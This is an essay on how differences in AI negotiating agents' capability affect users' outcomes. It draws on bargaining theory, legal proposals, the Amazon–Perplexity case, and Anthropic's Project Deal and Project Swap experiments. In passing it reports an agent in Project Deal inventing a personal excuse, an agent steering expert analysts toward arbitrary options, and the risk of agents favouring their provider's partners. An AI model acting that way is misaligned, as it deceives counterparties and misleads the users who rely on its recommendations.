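Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no other bargaining rules could do better in this case. More generally, whenever the two ranges of possible limits overlap, no voluntary procedure can complete every worthwhile deal without outside money. A buyer with a limit of $80 can always behave like one with a limit of $70, so any workable rules must leave him at least as well off as if he had. The same is true of the seller. The surplus has to cover these concessions, and in the example it can only if the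 gap between the two limits averages at least $50 across completed deals. The average gap across all worthwhile deals is just $33, but leaving out those with a gap below $25 raises it to exactly $50. An outsider could pay for the missing deals to be completed, but the payment would have to average at least $16.67 per meeting, as much as the whole surplus.

Better agents can't remove this loss, because the proof already assumes that both sides reason perfectly, and better agents may even cause it. Suppose a weak agent submits its principal's true limit, while a strong one submits whatever price serves its principal best against that opponent.

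| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | $8.33 | $8.33 | $16.67 |
| Weak | Strong | $3.70 | $11.11 | $14.81 |
| Strong | Strong | $7.03 | $7.03 | $14.06 |

If the buyer gets a strong agent while the seller still has a weak one, the seller loses more than half her gain and their combined gain falls. If she then gets a strong agent too, she recovers most of what she lost, but the combined gain falls again. Together, the buyer and seller would do best with two weak agents, yet each has a reason to upgrade.

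A company that controls the only channel between the two sides could do more damage. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the rules a profit-seeking broker would choose. In the same example, the broker allows a trade only if the buyer's limit is at least $50 above the seller's. That halves the surplus realised, and the broker keeps half of what remains. The bicycle, with a gap of $40, would not sell. A marketplace that supplied both agents and kept the difference between their prices would have the same incentive.

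The impossibility result has exceptions. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that an extra dollar matters equally to people however much money they have, and shows that fully efficient trade is then possible in some cases. This exception seems more likely to matter for a house than for a bicycle. The form of the market also matters. Aldridge cites experiments in which buyers and sellers made competing bids and offers in one open market. They soon realised nearly all of the possible surplus, even when there were few traders and none knew the others' limits. Programs that bid at random, barred only from trading at a loss, came close to human traders' efficiency. Two agents bargaining in private have no competing bids to correct their mistakes.

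### What guessing the limit is worth

An agent that can infer the other side's limit may secure deals that would otherwise fail, but it may also take the whole gain. Suppose a seller has a concert ticket that is worth nothing to her. The buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and her agent can make one final offer. The chance of a sale at price *p* is (100 − *p*)/100, so she expects to earn *p*(100 − *p*)/100. A price of $50 maximizes this amount: she sells half the time and earns $25 on average. Buyers who pay $50 gain $25 on average, but half of buyers value the ticket at less than $50 and don't buy, so the average gain across all buyers is $12.50.

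If the seller's agent can work out each buyer's exact value from his messages and past purchases, it charges $30 to a buyer who values the ticket at $30 and $90 to one who values it at $90. Every ticket sells, and total surplus rises by a third. The seller's average gain doubles to $50, while the buyers, who are the weaker side, lose all of theirs. Economists call this price discrimination, which means charging customers different prices according to what each is willing to pay.

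Between these extremes, the buyer's gain first rises and then falls as the agent's inference gets sharper. Suppose the agent can tell only whether a buyer's value is above or below $50. It still asks $50 from those above, so they are no worse off. It asks $25 from those below, and half of them now get a ticket. If the agent can infer values more precisely than this, buyers' gain starts to fall.

| What the seller's agent can infer | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
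|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $25.00 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| Whether the value is above $50 | $31.25 | $15.63 | $46.88 |
| Which quarter of the range it is in | $39.06 | $10.16 | $49.22 |
| The exact value | $50.00 | $0 | $50.00 |

A modest capability gap can therefore help the weaker side, but which buyers benefit depends on what the agent can tell apart. A buyer who values the item at $90 gains nothing from the first improvement and loses from the later ones.

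These figures also depend on the seller's agent making the final offer. If the buyer's agent can reply with its own offer, the negotiation becomes Rubinstein's game, where both sides have full information and patience decides the split. An agent gains the most from knowing the other side's limit if it can also refuse to move from its price. The agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' haggling tests kept making concessions, which may help explain why they took less than half of the surplus even when they knew the other side's limit.

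### Why a stubborn agent may beat a clever one

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that intelligence and skill in debate can be handicaps in bargaining, and that a party can gain by giving up its freedom to concede. He imagined a seller who knows that a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer can announce that he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. If the buyer is instead an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 "but not a cent more", and the board can't meet again for months, the seller can only take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

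A delegated agent can work in the same way. Suppose the bicycle buyer gives his agent a payment account that holds $45 and can't be topped up before the sale closes. The agent repeats its offer and ignores every argument. If the seller's agent has no better buyer, it will accept $45 over no sale, however skilled it is, leaving the buyer with $35 of the $40 surplus.

Such a commitment works only if the other side can see it and believes it can't change. Schelling pointed out that a buyer might bet a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller could then pay the third party to cancel the bet. A principal who approves every message has made no commitment, because the seller's agent can ask for a higher limit and wait. The opponent must also be capable enough to understand the situation, since a very weak agent may keep demanding $60 until the sale collapses.

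The greater danger is that both sides commit. If the buyer's agent can't go above $45 and the seller's agent can't go below $75, there is no sale. Suppose two flexible agents split the $40 evenly, and a stubborn agent gets $35 from a flexible one but nothing from another stubborn one. A stubborn agent then earns more on average than a flexible one whenever more than a quarter of opponents are flexible. If principals keep switching to whichever kind earns more, three-quarters of agents end up stubborn and 56% of negotiations fail.

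Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1990), in *Observable Contracts*, studied games in which players act through delegates whose contracts everyone knows. They proved that any outcome that can't be improved for one player without harming another can become the only equilibrium, given suitable contracts. Visible delegation can therefore support equal or very unequal splits, and knowing which agent is more capable won't be enough to predict the result.

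Most agents' instructions are private, and anyone can have an agent claim that its limit is $45. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that under standard conditions a contract the other side can't see doesn't act as a commitment, because the other side knows that the principal could secretly give more flexible instructions. But Katz also showed that those conditions typically fail in practice, and that terms a principal adopts for other reasons may then commit the agent as a side effect. A spending cap meant to prevent expensive errors might do this if opponents know that such caps are common. A widely used agent's reputation for never raising its first offer might do it too.

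Software also allows commitments that depend on the opponent. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues) gives the example of a divorcing couple who can each hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers always fight. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other but fight tough ones, so both spouses do best by hiring a flexible one. The lawyers must recognise each other's type, which might be easier for programs that can inspect each other's code than for agents that exchange only messages. Some conditional promises also contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both.

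Small changes in the rules can reverse who benefits. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) lets both sides in Rubinstein's game commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. With patience at 0.90 on both sides and commitment costs close to zero, the first proposer's share falls from 53% to 47%. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), the power to commit comes from the cost of backing down. Bargainers familiar with each other agree immediately, but other equilibria involve delay. When nobody knows which commitments the agents can make, bargaining theory is therefore better at identifying what matters than at predicting a price.

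### Where the two accounts disagree

If a weak agent loses because it knows less about the quality of the goods, as an uninformed trader does, a capability gap should cost its user little on a new phone in a sealed box. Bargaining theory implies that the gap could still cost the user a lot if the buyer would pay much more than the seller would accept. To test the two explanations, researchers could describe the goods completely, keep the same pair of agents and vary only the users' price limits. Hidden quality then couldn't explain any loss to the weaker side.

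The two accounts also disagree about deals between weak agents. In the phone refurbisher's market, strong agents among the sellers lower the price for everyone, including sellers who never meet them. In a private bargain over a good of known quality, strong agents elsewhere matter only if they change one side's alternatives or patience. The accounts also differ on the value of a second offer, which should protect a buyer whose opponent has guessed his limit but do little for the owners of used phones, because a competing refurbisher that faces the same mix of sellers would also offer $98.

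Deals fail under both accounts, but adverse selection drives away the owners of the best goods, while private limits stop the deals with the least surplus. A stronger agent that infers limits well should close more deals, at prices that suit its principal. If the stronger agent instead knows more about hidden defects, a cautious opponent should refuse more often. To tell these cases apart, an experiment has to record the failed deals, the quality of the goods and both parties' limits.

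An uninformed trader loses on average to an informed one, however stubbornly it trades. But when agents bargain over private values, a simple agent with a visible and unchangeable limit can beat a far more capable opponent. Researchers could test this with AI agents by giving the weaker model such a limit, showing it to the stronger model and seeing which principal gets the larger share.

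## Three proposed remedies: duties on agents, rules for markets and wider access

A buyer who pays $75 for the bicycle instead of $45 may have had a disloyal agent, a weak agent or no competing offer to hold the price down. Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Some legal scholars and consumer advocates want to put duties on the companies that provide agents. Researchers who design markets look for trading rules that make an agent's skill matter less. Others hope that strong agents will become cheap enough for everyone, if companies compete to supply them and sellers agree to deal with them.

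### Duties on the company behind the agent

Lawyers are fiduciaries, which means they must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes that Congress extend this duty to the companies that train the models behind AI agents and the companies that offer those agents to users. The duty can't fall on the agent itself, because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. Courts are unlikely to create the duty without a new statute. The common law recognises an agency relationship only when one party directly controls what the other does on its behalf, and an ordinary user has no such control over the company behind the software.

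The proposal contains four main obligations. The right-hand column applies them to the bicycle buyer.

| Obligation on the provider | What it could mean for the bicycle buyer |
|---|---|
| Disclose business relationships that could influence the agent | He learns that the marketplace pays his agent's provider a share of each sale |
| Do not steer users towards the provider's own products or partners against their interests | His agent can't pass over a cheaper bicycle to favour a partner's shop |
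| Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agrees to more | The provider can't use his $80 limit to help a seller |
| Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions | Very little, since a used bicycle is a small purchase |

The restriction on data matters most for bargaining, since one company may well supply the agents on both sides. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare violating it to a lawyer using one client's information to benefit another, which breaches the duty of loyalty even if the first client loses nothing. Disclosure alone would achieve less, because a buyer who knows about the commission still can't see which bicycles the agent passed over or why.

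The duty would apply only while an agent is using authority that its user has delegated. It would start with healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties, so it might not cover ordinary purchases, such as a bicycle, for a long time. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits would be enough to enforce it, because an agent that favours a partner's shop costs each user little and leaves no visible sign. They want providers to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, proposed in June 2026 and still a discussion draft in August, would require providers to register with the FTC and forbid agents to benefit their provider at the user's expense.

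Enforcing loyalty also requires a way to detect disloyalty. Visa, Stripe and other companies are developing technical standards for purchases by agents, which the consumer organisation Consumer Reports discussed publicly with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. According to Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*, these systems can log who authorised an agent and what the user consented to, but nobody has yet formally defined or measured loyalty. A log would show that the bicycle buyer authorised up to $80 and that his agent paid $75, but not whether the seller would have accepted $45.

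The main objection is that a loyal agent may still be a weak negotiator and pay $75 because it concedes too early. Anthropic's researchers suggested a partial answer after Project Swap, an experiment in which employees exchanged books through agents. In that experiment, a better model helped users about six times as much as an instruction to be ruthless. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the researchers pointed to American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price, and to the licensing exams that brokers and advisers must pass. They wrote that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

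An exam could keep the worst agents, such as the one that agreed to the $900 iPhone, out of the market. But two agents that pass can still differ in skill. Providers also replace their models often, so a certificate would soon be out of date.

Anthropic has also consulted law firms about how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable, Colliander reports, citing the Financial Times. The company explored having the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It is also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of other agents. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper.

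These choices would affect both the price and who is accountable for it. A signed mandate with a firm ceiling of $45, shown to the seller's agent, could work like the board's authorisation in Schelling's example, but frequent checks with the user would weaken it. An agent that considers whether the outcome is reasonable may give up money that a purely partisan one would keep.

### Market rules that leave less to skill

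The random bidding programs that Aldridge's survey mentions come from *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), an experiment by the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder on how much a market's success depends on the intelligence of its traders. They used a double auction, in which everyone can see the buyers' bids and the sellers' offers, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an offer. Their programs had no strategy or memory and named prices at random. Some also had a budget constraint, which barred them from trading at a loss.

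The random programs realised close to 100% of the possible surplus with the budget constraint, as human traders did, and less without it. The constraint works because it prevents buyers from bidding more than the good is worth to them. If one buyer bids at random between $0 and $80 and another between $0 and $50, the buyer with the higher limit makes the higher bid 69% of the time. So the goods tend to go to the people who value them most, even though the programs bid at random.

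But a market can realise the whole surplus and still give nearly all of it to one side. Suppose the bicycle owner's agent names random prices between her $40 limit and $100. A patient buyer's agent could wait for a price below $45, which would come up about once in 12 tries. The sale would still realise the full $40 surplus, but the owner would get less than $5 of it.

Competition among buyers would protect a seller with a less capable agent, because another buyer would probably accept a higher price first. Suppose three buyers would pay up to $80, $70 and $60 for a bicycle, and three owners of identical bicycles would accept no less than $40, $50 and $65. The total surplus is greatest, at $60, when the $80 and $70 buyers buy from the $40 and $50 owners. If the agents bargained in private pairs, either side could end up with all of it. In an open market, a price below $60 would attract a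 bid from the third buyer, and a price above $65 would attract an offer from the third owner. Both bicycles therefore sell for between $60 and $65, and the sellers get between $30 and $40 of the surplus. This means a capability gap can shift at most $10 between buyers and sellers, compared with $60 in private bargaining.

This protection depends on agents noticing better offers and acting on them. Microsoft found that the differences in performance between models in its simulated marketplace widened as the market became more complex. Models differed in how well they handled noisy search results and in how easily others could manipulate them. A weak agent may therefore lose some of the benefit of having more offers to choose from. The example also assumes identical bicycles, whereas two used ones rarely are. Shares in the same company are identical, which makes market rules much easier to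 apply to them. (Some economists would collect the orders that arrive within a short interval and fill them all at one price.)

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, propose building equality into the market itself. They expect agents to negotiate far more often than people can, which they call high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with high-frequency trading in shares. A small advantage in each deal could add up to a large one. They suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which the user's agent could spend on shared resources such as computing power, private datasets or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that a fair auction should pass an "envy test", meaning that nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

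Equal money would stop a rich user's agent from outbidding everyone else, but it would not make the agents equally skilled. In one of Tomašev and colleagues' examples, two users' agents want the same holiday accommodation, and one gives way in return for payment. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal credits, and the accommodation is worth 40 credits to Ana and 20 to Ben. Ana values it more, so she should get it and pay Ben. If she pays more than 20 credits, she would rather be in Ben's position, and if she pays less than 10, he would rather be in hers. Any payment from 10 to 20 credits therefore passes the envy test, and a better negotiator can still win its user up to 10 credits within that range.

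Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They write that more capable agents may bid more cleverly or make better use of what they buy, and that an unfair competition is unlikely to have a fair outcome. The scheme also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one. It suits resources that a community or platform can share out, but it is less suited to private sales, because someone selling a used bicycle wants money she can spend anywhere.

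### Strong agents for everyone

The capability gap would matter less if everyone could afford a good agent, and there are economic reasons to expect this. The best human negotiators are scarce and often charge a percentage of the deal. Software costs almost nothing to copy, as *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) points out, so competition should push down the price of agents. An agent could also draw on the experience of millions of deals, which would help someone who buys a home once a decade negotiate with a professional who sells them every week.

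According to Colliander, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, one of the researchers behind the contest of 180,000 negotiations, told the Financial Times that powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative. She also sees a danger that the gap in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

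The danger is greatest if agents negotiate better with more computing power. As Shahidi and colleagues note, the price of an agent could then rise with the value of the deal. If a better agent can win its user an extra 10% of the surplus, it is worth $4 on a bicycle with a surplus of $40, but $4,000 on a house with a surplus of $40,000. Nearly everyone might use the same cheap agent to buy a bicycle, while only wealthier buyers pay for the best one to buy a house. An expensive upgrade may also be wasted if the other side buys one too, as in the sealed-price example.

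Shahidi and colleagues expect the benefit of extra computing power to level off eventually. Agents could then become free services funded by advertising, or come bundled with a phone or a delivery subscription. This would narrow the capability gap, but an agent that depends on advertisers has a reason to favour them. Even a provider that takes no advertising could save money by using less computing power for customers who won't notice. A duty of loyalty could cover such conflicts of interest, so wider access may work better if agents have that duty.

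Who supplies the agent also matters. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which work for the user across many sites, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's own agent may have better information about the site and be easier to use, but it may favour the platform and ignore cheaper goods elsewhere. Platforms might also block independent agents and require customers to use the platform's. Andrey Fradkin, a co-author of the paper, works for Amazon, which has since sued to keep an independent agent out of its store.

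### Whether sellers let agents in

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and for refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). On 9 March 2026, a federal court issued an injunction that barred Perplexity from using Comet to buy from Amazon while the case continued. The case then went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. At a hearing in June, one judge worried that upholding the injunction could have unintended consequences and noted that Amazon's case relied on a decades-old computer fraud law, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

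On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction and sent the case back to the lower court. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the decision depended on the meaning of "access". The federal law on computer fraud applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never connect directly to Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason. An agent that visits a store from its provider's servers might not get the same protection.

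On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit again rejected Amazon's request to block Perplexity. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion, in which Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The ruling did not oblige Amazon to admit agents, because a store can still set terms of service for its own site. In the latest reported step in the case, on 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had also just blocked Meta's agent, Muse. Both moves rely on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Muse users who tried to shop at Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says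 that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also argues that shopping agents, like food delivery apps, should respect a business's decision not to take part.

Amazon sells at posted prices, so this dispute is not about bargaining skill. A seller that haggles would have a further reason to exclude agents, especially good ones, much as a market maker would prefer not to deal with informed traders. If such sellers admitted only their own agents, their customers could not use a strong independent one. Other sellers may prefer to admit outside agents for the extra business. Walmart, for instance, has announced a gateway for customers' agents.

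### What the disagreement turns on

A duty of loyalty would help users to the extent that their losses come from their agents' conflicts of interest rather than a lack of skill. Researchers could separate the two causes by having the same model bargain with and without a commission for its provider, then repeating the test with a better model. If most of the improvement came from using the better model, a duty of loyalty would leave most of the loss in place.

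The case for relying on competition between providers is weaker if users can't tell a good agent from a poor one. In Project Deal, participants did not notice that stronger models were getting better results. If the same is true of ordinary purchases, a provider has little to gain from selling a better negotiator, and certification might give buyers information they couldn't get from experience.

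Market rules can replace skill only if competing offers reduce the effect of a capability gap. An experiment could test this by having a strong and a weak agent bargain only with each other, then adding rival buyers and sellers to see whether the difference in their results shrinks. The outcome may depend on the goods, since rival offers are easier to compare for new phones than for used bicycles.

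Whether wider access can close the gap depends on how quickly the benefit of paying more for an agent levels off. If a $100 subscription gets a much better deal on a house than a $20 one, giving everyone a cheap agent will still leave some people at a disadvantage. If the difference is small, the greater obstacle may be sellers who refuse to deal with agents.

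## How much better models earned for their users in Anthropic's two marketplaces

Anthropic has run two experiments in which agents traded its employees' belongings, varying which of its models did the bargaining. Both times, the better model got its users better deals. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that result, because it sells the models it compared and the weaker one is its cheapest. It has less to gain from its other main finding, that users didn't notice the difference.

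### Four copies of the same market

The first experiment, Project Deal, ran for a week in December 2025, and Anthropic published the results in April 2026. It recruited 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office. Claude, its AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each volunteer had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what the person had earned and minus what they had spent.

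The agents traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A program picked agents at random to take turns, and on its turn an agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could approve or stop a deal, so the agents were fully delegated.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Only one of the four markets was real, and it was an all-Opus one. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the volunteers later met to exchange the goods. The volunteers didn't know which market was real or how the markets differed until they had completed a survey about all four.

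### Comparing each person with themselves

Someone with twenty attractive things to sell will make more deals than someone with three, whichever model does the selling. In a group of 69, chance could easily give Opus to more of the well-stocked sellers. Anthropic's analysis removes this problem with person fixed effects, which means that it compares each person's results under one model with the same person's results under the other. For the two mixed markets, the equation is

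deals = *aᵢ* + *b* × Opus + chance.

Here *aᵢ* is a number specific to person *i* that accounts for everything that stays the same in both markets, such as the person's belongings, tastes and instructions. "Opus" is 1 if the person's agent ran on Opus in that market and 0 if it ran on Haiku, so *b* is the number of extra deals a person gets with Opus. With only two markets, *b* is the average difference among the people who had Opus in one and Haiku in the other. If three such people made 8, 5 and 6 deals with Opus and 5, 4 and 4 with Haiku, *b* would be 2.

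The estimate was 2.07 extra deals. If the model made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand experiments. The gap is also large in practical terms, since the average volunteer took part in 5.4 deals in the real market.

Anthropic used the same method for prices, comparing what each item sold for across the four markets. The comparison used all 782 deals, in which 161 items sold at least twice. On average, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did and bought it for $2.45 less. Chance alone would produce differences this large about 3% of the time for selling and 1.5% for buying. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price, which was $20.05; the median was $12. That is far more than the 2% that weaker agents cost buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because used belongings have no settled price.

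The estimates imply the following prices for an item that would sell for $20 between two Haiku agents.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $20.00 |
| Opus | Haiku | $22.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | $17.55 |
| Opus | Opus | $20.23 |

If only one side upgrades, that side gains between two and three dollars. If both upgrade, the price hardly moves.

A simpler comparison gives a larger gap. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average of $24.18 and to other Opus agents at $18.63. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 estimated for having a Haiku buyer in the item-by-item comparison. Some of the rest probably arises because the two averages cover different items. Some may also come from Opus sellers doing unusually well against Haiku buyers, which the estimates in the table would not reflect because they are based on the assumption that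 a seller's advantage is the same against every buyer.

Even the item-by-item figures may overstate how much Opus agents gained by haggling. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose whom to deal with. If Opus agents were better at finding eager buyers, part of the $2.68 came from searching rather than haggling. Searching well also helps the user, but it need not leave the other side worse off.

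### Where the extra money came from

One lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with an Opus seller and $35 with a Haiku seller. The Opus agent opened at $60, and several interested buyers then bid the price up. The Haiku agent opened at $40 and let a buyer talk it down. Both agents had the same interview notes, so neither had more information about the ruby. The price difference came from the opening price and the use of rival buyers, as bargaining theory would predict.

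The Haiku seller of the only ruby didn't benefit from other buyers' interest, even though the market was open to all 69 agents. Rival bids should have protected weak sellers in such a market, as they did in the example of the three identical bicycles.

Opus agents were far from perfect negotiators. In the broken-bike deal that closed at $65, both agents ran on Opus. The buyer's agent had announced publicly that it could spend up to $100 on the right bicycle, but the seller's agent asked for about $75 and then offered to split the difference. An agent that fully exploited that disclosure could have charged much more, so the gap between Opus and Haiku may understate what a more skilled seller could take from a careless buyer.

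The price comparison can't detect losses from adverse selection because it compares sales of the same item. It can show whether a Haiku agent overpaid for a particular bicycle, but not whether Haiku agents bought more bicycles with cracked frames. The survey can't show this either, because volunteers completed it before they exchanged any goods. Hidden defects could become a bigger problem if agents invent facts, as one did in Project Deal when it said it had been busy moving into a new home while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog.

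### What instructions achieved

Some volunteers wanted their agents to haggle hard, while others wanted to seem nice because they would be trading with colleagues. Claude read the interviews and identified the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for roughly $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could easily be due to chance.

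The other effects were not clear either. Aggressive instructions raised an item's chance of selling by an estimated 5.2 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 43% of the time. Aggressive buyers actually paid 56 cents more, but that difference was even harder to distinguish from chance. Opus raised an item's chance of selling by an estimated 6.6 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 5.7% of the time, just above the 5% cutoff researchers normally use.

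The evidence on instructions is weaker than the evidence on models, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but the volunteers chose their own instructions. People who ask for aggressive bargaining may differ from others in what they own or how much they want to sell it. Anthropic also notes some tension with research by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that how people prompt their agents does affect the results.

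### What the users noticed

Volunteers rated the fairness of individual deals from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. On another seven-point scale, satisfaction was 0.2 points higher with Opus, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

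This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. With 28 people, at least 20 would have to prefer Opus for the result to meet the usual standard for statistical significance. Even if two-thirds of all users truly preferred Opus, a test this small would miss the preference about six times in ten. The 11 who preferred Haiku weren't necessarily mistaken either, because they were judging what they got as well as what they paid. Someone might reasonably prefer the market where the agent found a good lamp, even if it paid $3 too much.

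However, the volunteers could notice a difference much more easily than ordinary users could, because they saw their results from all four markets side by side. The owner of an agent normally sees one price for one bicycle, with nothing to compare it to. Suppose prices for comparable purchases vary by about $10 for reasons unrelated to the agent. A user would then need about 250 purchases with each of two agents to detect a difference of $2.50 reliably. At five purchases a week, both sets would take almost two years.

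A market maker makes thousands of trades and sees its profits and losses, so it can learn when to widen its spread. A user who doesn't notice the loss from having a weak agent has no reason to set a more cautious limit, buy a better agent or stay out of the market.

The Haiku agents didn't protect their users either. They made fewer deals and got worse prices, whereas a cautious agent should make fewer deals but on good terms. The Haiku agent selling the ruby opened $20 lower than the Opus agent did, although a seller worried about being outplayed should open higher.

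Unnoticed losses therefore change two predictions of the adverse selection models. Markets should be less likely to close, because users with weak agents keep trading when informed users would leave. The users with weak agents should also bear more of the loss themselves, as the phone company did when it hadn't allowed for strong agents.

Asking users to approve every deal may not help much. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked through a realistic statistical analysis with an AI agent that favoured options Anthropic had chosen at random. The analysts went along with the agent 86% of the time, even though they were experts making decisions in their own field. Someone buying a used bicycle would probably find it harder to overrule an agent that recommends paying $75.

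### Trading books without knowing the reader

In September 2026, Anthropic repeated the idea in a more controlled form with *Project Swap*. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and briefly told Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor, aiming to get everyone a book they would enjoy. Colliander puts the number of participants at 201.

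Each participant also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic measure how well the agents understood their users. For each of the 45 possible pairs of books, Anthropic checked whether the agent and its user preferred the same one. They agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for a conversation of about five minutes, but an agent that could bargain well enough to get either of two books would still choose the wrong one about four times in ten.

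Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their users. A better negotiator can't fix that, though interviewing users for longer might. Project Deal's interviews were similarly short, which may explain why an agent bought a snowboard its user already owned.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. With software, researchers can keep the books and the readers' tastes the same, change only the model, and average out the luck of who meets whom. They can't do this with people, who remember the previous round and get tired.

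In the original exchange, Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus gained about six times as much, roughly 0.12. Anthropic assigned the instructions itself, so this is better evidence than Project Deal's that users gain little by telling an agent to be tough. Doing so may even do harm in other settings, since Colliander reports that warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones in the MIT contest of 180,000 negotiations.

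Opus had an advantage of about 0.12 in trading books, which is evidence that strong agents do better for reasons beyond judging common value. A published book has little hidden quality, and its worth to a reader is mostly a matter of taste, so better judgment of common value alone should have given Opus almost no advantage. But some of the gain may have come from understanding readers better, which need not make anyone else worse off.

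### Money moved and value created

The extra $2.68 that an Opus seller gets for an item comes from the buyer. The two extra deals are harder to interpret, because Opus agents may have closed sales that Haiku agents would have lost, or they may have taken deals from Haiku agents by reaching a buyer first.

If Opus created many new deals, the all-Opus markets should have had the most. The real market, where every agent ran on Opus, had 186 of the 782 deals, while the other three markets averaged 199. The mixed markets could have averaged fewer than 186 only if the second all-Opus market had more than 224.

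If the mixed markets had about 199 deals each and half of the agents ran on each model, Opus users would have made about 6.8 deals on average and Haiku users about 4.7, compared with 5.4 when everyone had Opus. On these figures, Haiku users lost deals to Opus users and also lost about $12 over the week through worse prices. This calculation is rough because the number of deals varies by chance between markets. A market with fewer deals might also create more value if its agents matched goods to people better.

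Better models do create value when there is more to negotiate than price. In simulated supply negotiations, Liang and Xu compared the surplus the two sides achieved with the maximum possible. The weakest tier of models lost 9.0% of the possible surplus: 3.2 percentage points to failed deals, 1.7 to deals that left one party worse off, and 4.1 to poor terms. The strongest tier lost 1.1%, all of it to poor terms. The strongest models also took more for themselves when they could. As buyers, they recognised and exploited a seller who was in a hurry, while the weakest models did not use that advantage fully.

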